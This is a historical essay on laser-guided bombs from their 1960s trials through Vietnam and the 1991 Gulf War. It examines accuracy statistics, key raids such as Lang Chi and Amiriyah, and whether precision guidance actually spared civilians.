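More than 50 further drops, starting in November 1967, revealed faults that the trials had missed. Two of the first four bombs fell unguided because of battery trouble. Another fault, which took longer to find, involved a laser mount that two officers at Eglin had built for the rear cockpit of the F-4. A crew member aimed the beam out through the transparent canopy, and part of it bounced off the canopy's outer surface back to its inner surface and then down to the ground, where it made a second,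 weaker spot. A bomb could steer toward that spot and miss the target even though its guidance was working. Once the engineers understood the problem, they fixed it easily by making the seeker less sensitive, so that it ignored the weaker spot. deLeon thinks the bomb would have made a much poorer impression in Vietnam if they had not found the fault.

During the same tests, Texas Instruments moved the steering fins from the tail to the nose. This put the whole kit at the front in one piece, so it would fit many kinds of bomb.

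### The combat evaluation of 1968

From May to August 1968 the 8th Tactical Fighter Wing tested the bombs in combat, flying from Ubon, Thailand. It used two versions, the old 750-pound bomb with steering fins at the back and the 2,000-pound Mark 84 with the new nose kit. The lighter bomb had a CEP of 75 feet and the heavier one 20 feet, which was better than the requirement. One in four of the heavier bombs was a direct hit. Air & Space Forces Magazine puts the average CEP at the start of the Vietnam War at 420 feet.

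By the CEP formula, a 90% chance of landing at least one bomb within 20 feet of a target would take four of the heavier bombs or 47 of the lighter ones.

The lighter bomb was less accurate in combat than on the test range. Its CEP was 40 feet in its last Florida trials, in April 1968, and nearly twice that in combat. The Norden bombsight's CEP had increased far more, and over Germany was roughly eleven times what it had been in trials. Unlike the bombs that Norden crews dropped, the laser-guided bomb could correct much of its error as it fell. It could not do so if cloud or smoke hid the laser spot, and the combat evaluation took place over the southernmost part of North Vietnam and Laos, where the defences were lighter than around Hanoi.

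The Air Force then ordered 1,000 more kits, all for the 2,000-pound bomb, and decided to stop using the 750-pound version. It had few good targets for the laser-guided bombs because President Johnson had already halted bombing over most of North Vietnam, and it did not demonstrate their capabilities there until 1972.

### What the makers wanted

Salonimer wanted to hit tanks. According to deLeon, Davis started from "the very general goal of improving bombing accuracy". Word recalled that Davis wanted crews to release at around 12,000 feet and never fly below 8,000, out of reach of much of the ground fire, and didn't want them to have to return to the same target. Texas Instruments wanted a way into the missile business, although deLeon found that it never expected to make much money from the bomb. At the end of the development programme, the Air Force managers wrote that the weapon would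 reduce sorties, costs, and losses of aircraft and aircrew.

The Air Force's analysts worked from much the same list. In late 1967 they compared guided and unguided bombs by the dollars and sorties needed to destroy a target. The laser-guided bomb needed the fewest sorties for 23 of 25 kinds of target, the exceptions being support for a rifle company in South Vietnam and aircraft in protective shelters in the North. Senior officials saw these studies when they approved production. In the accounts of deLeon and Gillespie, nobody counted civilians in the contracts, the requirement or the cost studies.

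That silence doesn't prove that nobody cared. deLeon was studying how the Air Force buys weapons and had no particular reason to ask, and some of the original reports were secret. Commanders had to think about civilians, if only because Washington did. Gillespie mentions that radar bombing near Hanoi risked more harm to the city than the government could politically accept, although the main reason for giving it up was the danger to the aircraft.

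Jeffrey Stern goes further in *How This Precision Weapon Reengineered Modern War* (2026), writing that the engineers were moved by the idea of "keeping both pilots and civilians out of harm's way". The publisher of Stern's *The Warhead* (2026) describes the weapon as "ostensibly humane" and intended to reduce civilian casualties. Stern may have good grounds for his claim. In *A Letter for Educators from Jeffrey E. Stern, Author of The Warhead* (2026), he mentions eight years of research and thousands of hours of interviews, and he may well have heard things that Gillespie did not.

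Even so, his examples are mostly about airmen. In the conversation that Bateman and Stern published in January 2026, he said that almost everyone involved wanted to save people rather than hurt them, and the people he went on to mention were American aircrew over Vietnam. He also thinks the bomb solved a political problem, because the rules of engagement kept pilots from bombing airfields and missile sites where Soviet or Chinese advisers might be present. Washington feared that killing them would widen the war. That was a reason to want accuracy, but it had little to do with protecting Vietnamese villagers. Engineers who look back on the 1960s after decades of hearing about humane smart bombs may also remember their hope of sparing civilians as larger than it was.

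Some of the makers probably hoped to spare civilians, but none of them had to design for it, and the choice of bomb in 1968 suggests that their hope carried little weight. An air force that could hit within 20 feet might have tried smaller bombs, which would do less damage to whatever stood nearby. The Air Force reasoned instead that a target important enough for a guided bomb deserved a more powerful one. The 2,000-pound bomb was also much more accurate than the other bomb it tried, so it may have been safer for people some distance from the target. But the new kit would fit many bombs, and in deLeon's account the Air Force considered it only for those of 750, 2,000 and 3,000 pounds.

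## Laser-guided bombs in Vietnam, 1968 to 1973

President Johnson stopped the bombing of most of North Vietnam on 31 March 1968 and of the rest on 1 November. For more than three years afterwards, crews used laser-guided bombs mainly in Laos, along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the roads and tracks by which North Vietnam supplied its forces in the South. Most traffic there moved at night, so by day the crews looked for stationary targets such as parked trucks, bulldozers, ammunition dumps and anti-aircraft guns. Shortly before dark they cut the road at places that were hard to repair.

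The 8th Tactical Fighter Wing at Ubon had carried out the combat evaluation and remained the only Air Force wing with guided bombs throughout the war. Its commander, Colonel Larry Killpack, complained in 1971 that the staff officers who matched bombs to targets thought guided bombs too expensive for anything but rare and valuable targets, though his own crews found them cheaper than any other weapon against many routine ones. The crews used them freely when they could. Gillespie repeats a story that one crew told the bomb's makers about a Viet Cong sniper who had been firing on American troops at a road junction. The aircraft drove him out of a tree, and he fled on a bicycle. The laser operator kept the beam on him until the bomb landed, and the crew saw a bent bicycle at the edge of the crater. Gillespie heard the story from an engineer more than thirty years later, so the details may have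 been embellished, but by that stage of the war crews were certainly using a weapon designed for bridges against very small targets.

The equipment improved during these years. The first designator, fixed to the cockpit rail of an F-4, required the pilot to circle the target in a steady left turn, which was tolerable over Laos but very dangerous near Hanoi. The newer Pave Knife hung under the aircraft in a swivelling pod and left the pilot free to manoeuvre. From late 1970 a squadron of B-57G bombers found, marked and bombed targets at night without a second aircraft, using a guided 500-pound bomb instead of the 2,000-pound bomb the Air Force had preferred in 1968. In August 1971 a light aircraft below the clouds marked a target for an F-4 above them, and the bomb picked up the laser spot once it fell below the clouds. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *Air Power History*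 (2020), three of the twelve bombs dropped this way were direct hits.

### A CEP of zero

In December 1968 and January 1969 the wing dropped 42 laser-guided 2,000-pound bombs, and the Air Force scored 26 of them (62%) as direct hits. It reported a circular error probable (CEP), the radius within which half the bombs land, of zero. The CEP was zero because the scorers gave every direct hit a miss distance of zero, wherever on the target it had landed. It was also zero for the 184 impacts that crews filmed between January and July 1969.

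A true CEP of zero would mean that at least half the bombs landed exactly on their aim points, but the scorers recorded only that 26 of the 42 landed somewhere on the target. The figure also depends on the size of the target, because a bomb that lands 15 feet from its aim point would hit a large bunker but miss a truck. If the typical target was about ten feet in radius, a 62% hit rate corresponds to a CEP of about 8.5 feet. That is close to eight feet, the best combat figure Coonts and Tillman give in *First Laser Bombs Bust the Dragon's Jaw*. The crews also chose their own targets and mostly bombed where the defences were weak, so the figures show how the bomb performed in favourable conditions.

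### The bridge at Thanh Hoa

On 30 March 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with some 120,000 soldiers and more than 200 tanks. President Nixon, who was bringing American troops home, authorised air strikes north of the border within days. On 10 May he extended them to most of North Vietnam in a campaign called Linebacker, later Linebacker I. The Air Force could now attack the bridge whose photograph had started the Texas Instruments project in 1965.

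The Thanh Hoa bridge carried a railway and two roads over the Song Ma river, 70 miles south of Hanoi. The Vietnamese called it the Dragon's Jaw. It was 540 feet long, with two steel spans that met on a concrete pier 16 feet thick, and hills braced both ends. On 3 April 1965, 31 F-105 fighter-bombers attacked it, half carrying 750-pound bombs and half carrying Bullpups, radio-controlled missiles with a 250-pound warhead. One pilot said the Bullpups simply bounced off. The next day 46 aircraft dropped about 300 bombs, again with little effect. Later raids closed the bridge for short periods, and the Air Force also tried floating large mines down the river. By 1972 North Vietnamese crews had repaired the damage and added eight concrete piers near the approaches.

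Accounts of the effort before 1972 differ widely. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives 871 sorties and 11 aircraft lost for the Air Force and Navy combined. Spencer (2019), in *Dragon's Jaw*, quotes the same figures from Walter Boyne, a historian and former combat pilot. Gillespie's dissertation gives 700 sorties, 12,500 tons of bombs and 29 aircraft lost, which he took from a report by Pacific Air Forces, the Air Force's headquarters for the region. In a HistoryNet magazine article, he gives 869 sorties. Another HistoryNet article gives 12 aircraft lost by the end of March 1968, with 13 airmen dead or missing and seven captured.

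The figures of 871 and 869 sorties probably come from the same tally, and so may the losses of 11 and 12. The Pacific Air Forces figures are inconsistent. If 700 sorties dropped 12,500 tons, each carried about 18 tons, but the F-105s that bombed the Paul Doumer bridge near Hanoi in October 1967 carried only three tons each. The tonnage probably includes bombs aimed at other targets in the area. The 29 losses may include aircraft shot down over the same area on other missions, though Gillespie doesn't say so. For the bridge itself, 871 sorties and 11 aircraft lost are the better figures.

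The first attack with the new bombs came on 27 April 1972. Eight F-4s carried 2,000-pound guided bombs, and four others flew ahead to scatter chaff, thin metallic strips that confuse radar. Clouds prevented the crews from keeping a laser on the target, so they dropped five television-guided bombs instead. These closed the bridge to vehicles but brought down neither span.

The weather was better on 13 May. The attackers used nine 3,000-pound and fifteen 2,000-pound laser-guided bombs, and 48 unguided 500-pound bombs. The western span came off its abutment, and the rest was so badly twisted that no train could cross for months. No aircraft was damaged. Lavalle (1976), in the official Air Force history *The Tale of Two Bridges and The Battle for the Skies*, counts 14 strike aircraft, Gillespie 12, and Coonts and Tillman 16. Gillespie may be counting only the aircraft with guided bombs, since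 twelve F-4s with two each would account for all 24. Four more aircraft with 12 unguided bombs each would account for the other 48 and bring the total to 16.

As popular accounts say, one mission brought down the span after seven years of bombing had failed to. But the North Vietnamese began repairs at once, and by Lavalle's count the Navy flew eleven more missions against the bridge and the Air Force two more before late October to keep it closed.

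Thanh Hoa was also an unusually hard target. Spencer writes that unguided bombs destroyed every target except this bridge among the 27 that American planners had first listed as critical. Because the bridge is famous, the gain from guidance looks larger than it was for an ordinary bridge. Bomb weight also mattered. Several of the light bombs dropped in 1965 hit the bridge but did little damage, and some of the guided bombs used in 1972 were four times as heavy.

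The mile-long Paul Doumer bridge, which carried most of Hanoi's rail traffic over the Red River, is a fairer comparison, since unguided bombs could bring it down. In August 1967, 36 aircraft dropped 94 tons of bombs and cut one rail span and two road spans, but trains were crossing again by early October. It took two more rounds of attack and 113 F-105 sorties to leave the bridge closed at the end of the year, and the defenders shot down two aircraft and damaged 15. On 10 May 1972 the Air Force sent 16 F-4s, twelve with laser-guided bombs and four with television-guided bombs. They knocked down a span, and no train crossed until March 1973. Guidance cut the number of aircraft needed against this bridge perhaps in half for a single raid, and by more for a lasting closure, though continued bombing around Hanoi must also have slowed repairs.

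The Ubon wing destroyed 106 bridges between 6 April and 30 June 1972 with very few laser designators. Seven of its F-4s had Pave Knife pods and twelve had the older cockpit lasers. Texas Instruments was by then making more than 2,000 guidance kits a month, so the shortage of designators and clear weather limited precision bombing.

### The power station at Lang Chi

The Soviet-designed Lang Chi hydroelectric station, about 60 miles up the Red River from Hanoi, could supply three quarters of the electricity that Hanoi's industry and defences needed. American planners wanted it destroyed because they were bombing the country's other power plants and this one could make up the loss. But the generators were in a building at the foot of a dam, and planners estimated that as many as 23,000 civilians would die if the dam broke. The president and his defence secretary would not accept that risk,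 so the station had stayed off the list of permitted targets.

In 1972, after its crews had spent a month dropping guided bombs on bridges near Hanoi, the Seventh Air Force told Washington that it could destroy the generators and leave the dam intact. Washington approved the raid on the absolute condition that the dam not be damaged. On 10 June, F-4s from Ubon put twelve 2,000-pound laser-guided bombs through the roof of the main building, which measured 50 by 100 feet. The bombs destroyed the turbines, the generators and the transformer yard, and the station stayed out of action for the rest of Linebacker I. The dam and its spillway were undamaged. One of the airmen told Gillespie that after the last bomb the crew turned the Pave Knife camera toward the dam "to prove to the world we didn't drop that dam".

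The size of the roof allows a rough estimate of how much guidance helped. If misses follow a bell curve and the CEP is 20 feet, about 86% of bombs aimed at the middle of the roof will land on it. With the 400-foot CEP of unguided bombing from medium altitude, about 0.7% will. At that rate, twelve hits would take about 1,750 bombs, and hundreds of the misses would land on or near the dam, so no commander could have met Washington's condition with unguided bombs.

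The raid was still a gamble, because the planners could not be sure that every bomb would go through the roof. Coonts and Tillman give the laser-guided bomb a reliability of 85% over the year. If each of the twelve bombs independently had that chance of guiding properly, the chance that all twelve would do so was about 14%. The odds at Lang Chi were probably better, because the crews were hand-picked and the weather was good. One stray bomb also might not have broken the concrete dam.

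The fullest legal account of the raid is *Linebacker and the Law of War* (1983) by W. Hays Parks, an American government lawyer who specialised in the law of war. It presents Lang Chi as a rare case in which officials weighed expected civilian deaths against the value of one particular target. Parks thought the law at the time condemned only civilian losses so large that they amounted to a deliberate attack on the population. Additional Protocol I, which states adopted five years after the raid, requires attackers to weigh expected civilian deaths against the target's value in each attack.

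Parks would also exclude some deaths from the comparison, including those of civilians working in a lawful target such as a power plant. He mentions no deaths at Lang Chi. The usual account of the raid mentions only the 23,000 civilians downstream, not any workers who may have been in the building on 10 June.

### What commanders could attack in 1972

During Rolling Thunder, the campaign of 1965 to 1968, the White House chose targets in weekly batches. If bad weather prevented an attack, the target might disappear from the list for months. Pilots needed special permission to attack anything within 30 nautical miles of Hanoi or 10 of Haiphong, and they rarely got it for smaller zones inside those limits. *Rolling Thunder and the Law of War* (Parks, 1982) describes how bitterly airmen complained about these restrictions. In Linebacker I, the inner zones disappeared and the outer ones shrank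 to 10 nautical miles around Hanoi and 5 around Haiphong. Commanders chose their own targets from a long approved list and could attack them again without asking.

The rule about civilians changed too. Under Johnson, crews had to avoid any injury to the population. In 1972 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told commanders to take reasonable precautions and to minimise civilian casualties as far as the safety of their own aircraft allowed. Parks approved of the change. He thought the old rule was stricter than the law required and blamed it on officials' "paranoiac fixation" with civilian deaths. Some targets remained off limits, including the Haiphong docks, the Ministry of Defence and a power plant in a crowded part of Hanoi.

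Guided bombs led officials to see a building near a dam or a housing district as a reasonable target. Gillespie writes that Linebacker's planners were as anxious as Rolling Thunder's to avoid civilian deaths, but that a sensitive place nearby no longer ruled out an attack. The Seventh Air Force, however, ordered crews to use only laser-guided bombs against targets in heavily populated areas. Its commander, General John Vogt, later said, "I never used anything but laser guided bombs in and around populated areas."

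North Vietnam ran its air defences from a headquarters at Bach Mai, on the edge of Hanoi, less than 500 metres from a hospital with 940 beds. Washington withheld permission to attack the headquarters until the last part of Rolling Thunder. American aircraft bombed it several times in Linebacker I, and Parks attributes this to improvements in weapons and aircraft.

Accuracy was only one reason the bombing restrictions were relaxed, and Nixon's temperament was probably a larger one. He wrote that, unlike Johnson, he had "the will in spades". On 6 April 1972 he promised Vogt that the White House would not pick the targets, more than a month before guided bombs brought down the Thanh Hoa and Doumer bridges. On 15 and 16 April he sent B-52 heavy bombers with unguided bombs against supply and fuel depots around Hanoi and Haiphong. Parks also mentions that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs now had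 a lawyer on his staff who could tell commanders how much the law of war permitted. The restrictions would have been relaxed in some form without laser-guided bombs, but the raid on Lang Chi would almost certainly not have happened.

Better weapons can make the rules stricter as well as looser. In a foreword to Spencer's study, the retired Australian legal officer Chris Hanna argues that an air force's duty to take feasible precautions grows with its capabilities, so a commander who has guided bombs must consider whether he is obliged to use them. Hanna doesn't think this outlaws unguided bombs, because the commander still chooses the weapon and may also weigh the safety of his own force. Vogt's order for populated areas is an early example of a commander treating guided bombs as the precaution to take, whether or not he thought the law required it.

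The order could not protect people from guided bombs that missed their targets. On 11 October 1972 a laser-guided bomb hit the French embassy in Hanoi while Henry Kissinger was negotiating with the North Vietnamese in Paris. On 21 December another, aimed at Hanoi's railway station, hit the Cuban chancellery. A third lost its guidance and landed on the headquarters of the ruling party, which was a forbidden target. Parks tells these stories in his footnotes, partly as jokes. These were ordinary aiming errors, and they happened in the middle of a city because commanders trusted the bombs enough to drop them there.

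### Ten thousand guided bombs

Between February 1972 and February 1973 the Air Force dropped just over 10,500 laser-guided bombs, over 90% of them 2,000-pounders. About 5,100, or 48%, were direct hits. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports a circular error probable (CEP) of 25 feet for another 4,000. The remaining 1,400 or so, about 13%, landed farther away, which is consistent with the 85% reliability.

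General William Momyer, a former commander of the Seventh Air Force, put the chance of damaging a target with one bomb at 80% to 90%. His estimate assumed clear weather and a target that the explosive could destroy, and it would have included near misses that did damage. A 2,000-pound bomb could cause harm at a distance without a direct hit. In May 1972 an American marine at the My Canh river watched an F-4 destroy two tanks with two laser-guided bombs. Fragments from the second bomb set fire to dozens of vehicles on a road several hundred yards away. Those were enemy vehicles, but the fragments would have travelled as far in a town.

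The direct-hit rate was lower than the first winter's 62%, although the crews had much more practice. They were now bombing in larger numbers, often through heavy fire, and against a wider range of targets.

Laser-guided bombs were a tiny part of the bombing. Air & Space Forces Magazine puts all guided weapons at less than 1% of the munitions used in the war. Clodfelter (2015) gives the total weight of bombs as about eight million tons, with one million dropped on North Vietnam, three million on Laos and Cambodia, and four million on South Vietnam. The 10,500 laser-guided bombs of 1972 and early 1973 weighed roughly 10,500 tons, or 0.13% of the total. They cannot have made much difference to the number of civilians who died in the war as a whole, so any reduction in deaths would have to be found in the places where crews dropped them.

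No good figure exists for civilian deaths in Linebacker I, the campaign in which guided bombs mattered most. Parks gives none, although he argues that commanders took all reasonable precautions. Debate at the time was mostly about the dikes that protected the Red River valley from floods. North Vietnam accused the Americans of bombing them on purpose. Nixon denied it and said that attacks on dikes, dams and populated areas might shorten the war but would leave "a legacy of hatred". The American investigation found slight damage to some dikes near real targets such as railways and fuel stores. Aerial photographs support that finding, and even some leading opponents of the war doubted Hanoi's charge. But a survey of dikes is of little use for estimating how many people died around the railways and fuel stores.

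### The B-52 raids of December 1972

Weather had limited the guided bomb all year. Between 8 May and 12 August, crews cancelled 42% of strikes on primary targets in North Vietnam because of bad weather. By August planners were listing targets that B-52s could find by radar through cloud, such as rail yards, airfields and large depots. On 23 October, with a peace agreement apparently close, Nixon halted the bombing north of the 20th parallel. The talks broke down in December, and he ordered an all-out attack on the Hanoi and Haiphong areas.

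This second campaign, Linebacker II, lasted from 18 to 29 December. Only two and a half days were clear enough for crews to bomb by sight, so B-52s with unguided bombs did most of the bombing. Planners gave them targets away from crowded districts, or large enough to contain most of a bomber's load, and chose approach routes that kept the bombs off nearby villages. Crews had to be certain of the aiming point and to fly straight and level for about four minutes before release. This made the bombing more accurate but left them more exposed to air defenses, as it had the Norden crews over Germany. On 20 December, surface-to-air missiles brought down six B-52s.

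North Vietnam counted 1,318 civilian deaths in the campaign, and Parks accepts the figure for the sake of argument. He objects that it includes people who were working in lawful targets or manning anti-aircraft guns, and people killed when some of the more than 1,000 missiles the defenders fired fell back on the city. He would also exclude civilians who died on Kham Thien, a residential street in Hanoi, because in his account missiles hit a B-52 as it was about to release its bombs, which then scattered. He thinks the same thing happened over the Bach Mai hospital, which bombs struck on 21 December. Hanoi first reported that the bombs had killed or wounded many patients and staff, but later acknowledged that it had already moved them out, leaving only caretakers.

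Some of these objections are fair, since a falling missile can kill people and nobody has separated those deaths from the rest. The argument about damaged bombers is weaker. Planners knew that missiles would hit some of the aircraft they sent over Hanoi, and a bomber hit over a city drops its load on the city. Parks is assigning legal blame, not counting who died because of the raids.

By any count, the raids killed far fewer people than the bombing of Tokyo in March 1945, when 80,000 or more died in one night. Critics who compared the two campaigns were wrong about the scale. But guided bombs explain little of the difference, since most of the bombs were unguided. The choice of targets and the rules for the crews kept the toll down, as did the North Vietnamese government's evacuation of Hanoi and Haiphong, which had begun before the raids.

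### Sparing civilians and permitting raids

Whether guided bombs spared civilians in 1972 depends on what would otherwise have happened at each target. American aircraft would have attacked the bridges and rail lines around Hanoi anyway, as they had in 1967. Guided bombs replaced a much larger number of unguided ones there, so fewer people living nearby must have died, though nobody counted the deaths. At Lang Chi, the alternative to the guided raid was no raid, because two administrations had refused to risk the dam. The bombs spared 23,000 people from a danger created by the decision to attack. Any workers in the building were worse off than if there had been no raid.

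Gillespie argues that precision bombing gave American leaders new choices by letting them put more pressure on North Vietnam without sending troops back. Much of this argument is sound. Half of the Seventh Air Force's aircraft had left the region before the invasion, and the public would not have accepted heavy losses. Bombs that closed a bridge with 16 aircraft allowed a smaller force to do serious damage. Photographs of intact dams and dikes also helped Nixon's government answer its critics, which Johnson's government had struggled to do.

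The stronger claim, that precision made the renewed air war possible, is hard to reconcile with the dates. Nixon resumed the bombing in April, before guided bombs had proved effective over the North, and in December he ordered the most intense raids of the war in weather that prevented the use of most guided bombs. He was willing to bomb with whatever weapons he had. Guided bombs changed which places he could bomb at acceptable risk and how much damage a limited force could do there.

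American officials came out of the war believing that they could strike one building and leave its neighbours standing. The protection of civilians, absent from the contracts and cost studies of the 1960s, became a standard argument for the weapon. By Gillespie's account, a 1976 RAND study listed the chance to disable military targets without collateral damage among the weapon's main political advantages and called it morally attractive. The United States did not use guided bombs in combat again until thirteen years after its withdrawal from Vietnam, so for most of that time the argument rested on successes like Lang Chi.

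## The Gulf War of 1991

In September 1974 James Digby, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, told a conference in Boston how he expected guided weapons to change war. Accuracy no longer depended much on range, he said, and "if a target can be acquired, it can usually be hit". Armies would need less explosive to destroy a military target and would do less damage to its surroundings. Armed forces had increasingly bombed civilians and civilian industry since the start of the century, and Digby saw a hopeful sign that guided weapons would reverse this trend. He also wondered whether an army could now obey a strict limit on civilian damage without losing any efficiency, and whether governments might negotiate such a limit. A year later, Digby's *Precision-Guided Weapons* (1975) made the slightly weaker claim that the trend "can be reversed".

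In *The Technology of Precision Guidance*, Digby (1975) expected most guided weapons to need clear daylight for years to come. He thought an attacker might go back to carpet bombing if the enemy hid well, and that this risk should make armies hesitate before using cities as strong points. He also warned that terrorists would probably obtain guided weapons and fire them at airliners, trains and crowds. His forecast about civilians assumed that the target had already been found and correctly identified. He expected guided weapons to favour defenders, who can hide more easily than advancing troops, but in 1991 they helped the attacker far more.

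### Why the bombs spread slowly

The bombs kept improving after Vietnam. Blackwelder writes that the Paveway series had reached its third generation by 1991, and that Israel had used precision bombs in combat in 1973, Britain in the Falklands in 1982 and the United States over Libya in 1986. Most air units still could not drop them. *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), an evaluation by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, counted 229 American aircraft able to deliver laser-guided weapons in the Gulf War. The United States had sent about 1,600 combat aircraft.

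Price was one reason the air force bought fewer guided bombs than unguided ones and used them sparingly. The average laser-guided bomb used in 1991 cost more than $30,000, 47 times the $649 average for an unguided one. The guidance kits had cost $3,100 in 1972, or about $10,000 in 1991 money, so the price had perhaps tripled. However, the newer bombs could do more, and the later figure may include the bomb itself. Some pilots in the Gulf had orders to use guided weapons only on valuable targets such as tanks and artillery. Staff officers had reasoned the same way about the Ubon wing's bombs in 1971.

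The armed forces were also preparing to fight the Soviet Union in Europe, where cloud would often hide the laser spot. According to GAO, the cloud ceiling is at or below 3,000 feet 64% of the time in St Petersburg and 9% of the time in Baghdad. Before 1991 American crews trained mainly to attack from low altitude to stay under Soviet radar, and a bomb released low has only seconds to find the laser spot and steer toward it.

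Designers had meanwhile found a cheaper way to bomb accurately, which Blackwelder traces back to the Norden bombsight. Computers in the F-16 and other new fighters calculated the moment of release so well that crews could hit small targets with unguided bombs. But the computers could only estimate the wind below the aircraft, so bombs dropped from higher up missed by more. This mattered little while crews planned to fly low.

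### The air campaign

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition began bombing on 17 January 1991. The campaign lasted 43 days, with a ground offensive only in the last 100 hours. American aircraft flew about 40,000 attack sorties. On average, they dropped 85% as much tonnage per day as the United States had dropped on Germany and Japan in the Second World War.

Guided munitions made up 8% of the total by weight and 84% of the cost. Their share by number was smaller, with one guided munition for every 19 unguided, presumably because guided bombs tended to be heavier. After losing two aircraft over Baghdad on the third day, commanders stopped sending large daylight raids of F-16s with unguided bombs against the city. In the deserts of Kuwait and southern Iraq, aircraft dropped about 39,000 tons of unguided bombs on "kill boxes", areas where Iraqi troops had dug in.

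Human Rights Watch, in *Needless Deaths in the Gulf War* (1991), estimated that the air war directly killed no more than about 2,500 to 3,000 civilians, a small number for such heavy bombing. This was partly because of precision guidance and partly because most of the tonnage fell in the desert, where few civilians lived.

The F-117 became the symbol of the campaign. Its shape made it very hard to detect by radar, and it flew only at night, carrying laser-guided bombs. An infrared camera recorded what the pilot saw as he held the laser on the aim point. Generals played these recordings at press briefings, and television audiences around the world watched a bomb drop into a building exactly where the cross-hairs lay. Bellamy (1996), reporting GAO's findings, called the pictures of bombs falling down air vents "highly misleading".

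The bombing videos shown at briefings were genuine, but the briefers chose which ones to show. Over the whole war, the coalition delivered about 330 guided bombs and cruise missiles against targets in Baghdad, the city that viewers saw most. An infrared picture of a roof does not show who is under it. In May 1991 President Bush told the Air Force Academy that the air strikes had been "the most effective, yet humane, in the history of warfare", and praised the F-117 for "targeting soldiers, not civilians".

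### Counting the hits

The Pentagon reported to Congress in April 1992 that F-117s had dropped 2,040 bombs and that 1,634 of them, or 80%, had hit. The *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), which the Air Force commissioned from a team under the historian Eliot Cohen, gave almost the same result, with 1,664 direct hits, also 80%. The Survey's researchers had built a database of more than a million entries on strikes against 862 numbered targets. It recorded which aircraft had attacked what, when and with which bombs, but it was not designed to measure whether the bombs had worked.

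In April 1992, the Los Angeles Times article *Gulf War's Workhorse Weapons Lose Accuracy Points in Analysis* described a classified study in which F-117s had hit their primary targets on about 60% of missions, although senior officers had claimed 90%. Tomahawk cruise missiles had hit their targets slightly more than half the time.

After each night's flying, analysts in the F-117 wing watched the recordings and marked each bomb as a hit or a miss. GAO's auditors later compared those marks with the other entries for the same bombs in the wing's records.

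| F-117 bombs reported as hits | Number |
|---|---|
| All reported hits | 1,677 |
| Database also gives a distance by which the bomb missed | 360 |
| No video | 96 |
| Faulty video, or impact not recorded | 69 |
| Remarks that contradict a hit, such as "one bomb no guide" | 49 |
| At least one of these problems | 535 |
| None of these problems | 1,142 |

The wing relaxed its standards for the war. In training it called any miss of more than three feet a gross error and scored a bomb without video as a miss. In combat it counted a bomb as a hit if the bomb had probably hurt the enemy, even if it missed one ammunition bunker and struck the next. This rule makes sense for judging damage to an ammunition depot, but in a city a bomb that strikes the next building might hit a block of flats.

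GAO concluded that the hit rate was between 55% and 80%. The lower figure counts every doubtful hit as a miss, which is too harsh. Recorded miss distances ran up to 540 feet, but half were about 16 feet or less, and a 2,000-pound bomb that lands 16 feet away usually still has the intended effect. If bombs that were doubtful only because of a recorded miss distance are counted as hits, the rate is about 72%, which is probably close to the true figure. In 1972 and early 1973, 48% of the Air Force's laser-guided bombs scored direct hits under a stricter definition, so much of the advance since Vietnam lay in bombing a defended capital at night without losing an aircraft.

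Weather prevented nearly as many hits as inaccuracy did. Of 2,271 planned F-117 strikes, 569 ended without a bomb being dropped, 412 because of weather. F-117s therefore dropped bombs on 75% of planned strikes, and multiplying this by the hit rate gives a 41% to 60% chance that a planned strike hit its target.

The makers of the newest Paveway had advertised "one target, one bomb". GAO looked at 20 targets attacked with this model and found that each had received at least two bombs, with an average of four and a maximum of ten. Poor aim can't fully explain these numbers, because even at a 55% hit rate, three bombs give a 91% chance of at least one hit. The Pentagon answered that most of these targets were bridges or hardened bunkers, which often need several direct hits, and GAO agreed. Commanders also sent aircraft back because they did not know what earlier bombs had done. At Tallil airfield,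 at least seven laser-guided bombs hit one bunker, although the video showed that the third and fourth had done enough damage.

GAO's broadest figure is weaker evidence. GAO found that each destroyed target had received, on average, 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions. But a single numbered target could be a whole air base with many aim points, so the average is a poor measure of how many bombs it took to hit one of them.

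The more serious limits were in finding and identifying targets. To avoid anti-aircraft fire, commanders soon moved most attacks to medium and high altitude, on the principle that no Iraqi target was worth an allied pilot. From that height, pilots often could not tell a tank from a truck, or whether an earlier attack had hit it. American planners knew of so few of Iraq's nuclear-related sites that they targeted fewer than 15% of them. Crews hunted Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers throughout the war without a confirmed kill.

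The Defense Department partially agreed with each of GAO's three recommendations, and its letter of March 1996 did not dispute the conclusions. In a separate comment, it accepted that the 80% rate had been "exaggerated information", but argued that two bombs in five on target was still a "quantum leap" in accuracy. Its officials had misread the two-in-five figure, which is the lowest estimate for planned strikes, including those called off because of cloud. At least 55% of the bombs that crews dropped were hits. The letter also repeated Bush's description of the air strikes as the most effective yet humane in history.

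Others were less willing to concede, including an official named Frostic, who objected, according to The Spokesman-Review, that the complex weapons had faced the toughest defences and so could not be compared with older ones. Correll complained in *GAO Launches a Dud* that the auditors had made guided weapons look no better than old ones. This is a little unfair, because GAO wrote that guided bombs plainly needed fewer tries against small targets. It cited a Navy-sponsored study of a few bridges, where unguided bombs took substantially more attempts but cost less. GAO was arguing about what the Pentagon should buy. Its auditors had been asked about cost and military effect, and they did not try to measure whether the bombing had been humane.

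### The Amiriyah shelter

Before dawn on 13 February 1991, two F-117s each dropped a 2,000-pound laser-guided bomb on a concrete bunker in Amiriyah, a residential district of western Baghdad. Both bombs went through the roof, as the pilots intended. Several hundred civilians, mostly women and children, were sleeping inside. The usual Iraqi figure is 408 dead, while Human Rights Watch estimated 200 to 300. By either count, the attack caused roughly a tenth of all civilian deaths from the bombing campaign.

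American planners had listed the building as a command post, citing its hardened, camouflaged roof, the fence and guards, the military vehicles seen nearby and the radio signals that intelligence agencies had traced to it. These signs all fitted a headquarters, but most also fitted a well-protected public shelter in a country at war. American officials knew that Iraq had built the bunker as a shelter during its war with Iran. They maintained afterwards that the Iraqi military was using it in 1991 and that they had not known civilians slept there.

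Human Rights Watch did not accept this. It argued that attackers who know a building has been a civil defence shelter must give warning before they treat it as a military target, and the Americans gave none. The evidence of military use has never been fully published, so the dispute can't be settled. The planners chose the wrong building if it held no command post, but even if it did, they misjudged the number of people inside by several hundred, so any judgement of proportionality was based on a false number.

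Either way the fault came before the bombs were released, and their accuracy probably made it deadlier.

A day later, a British aircraft attacked a bridge in Falluja with laser-guided bombs. One of them failed to guide and fell on a market, killing dozens of people. Local accounts put the toll at about 130.

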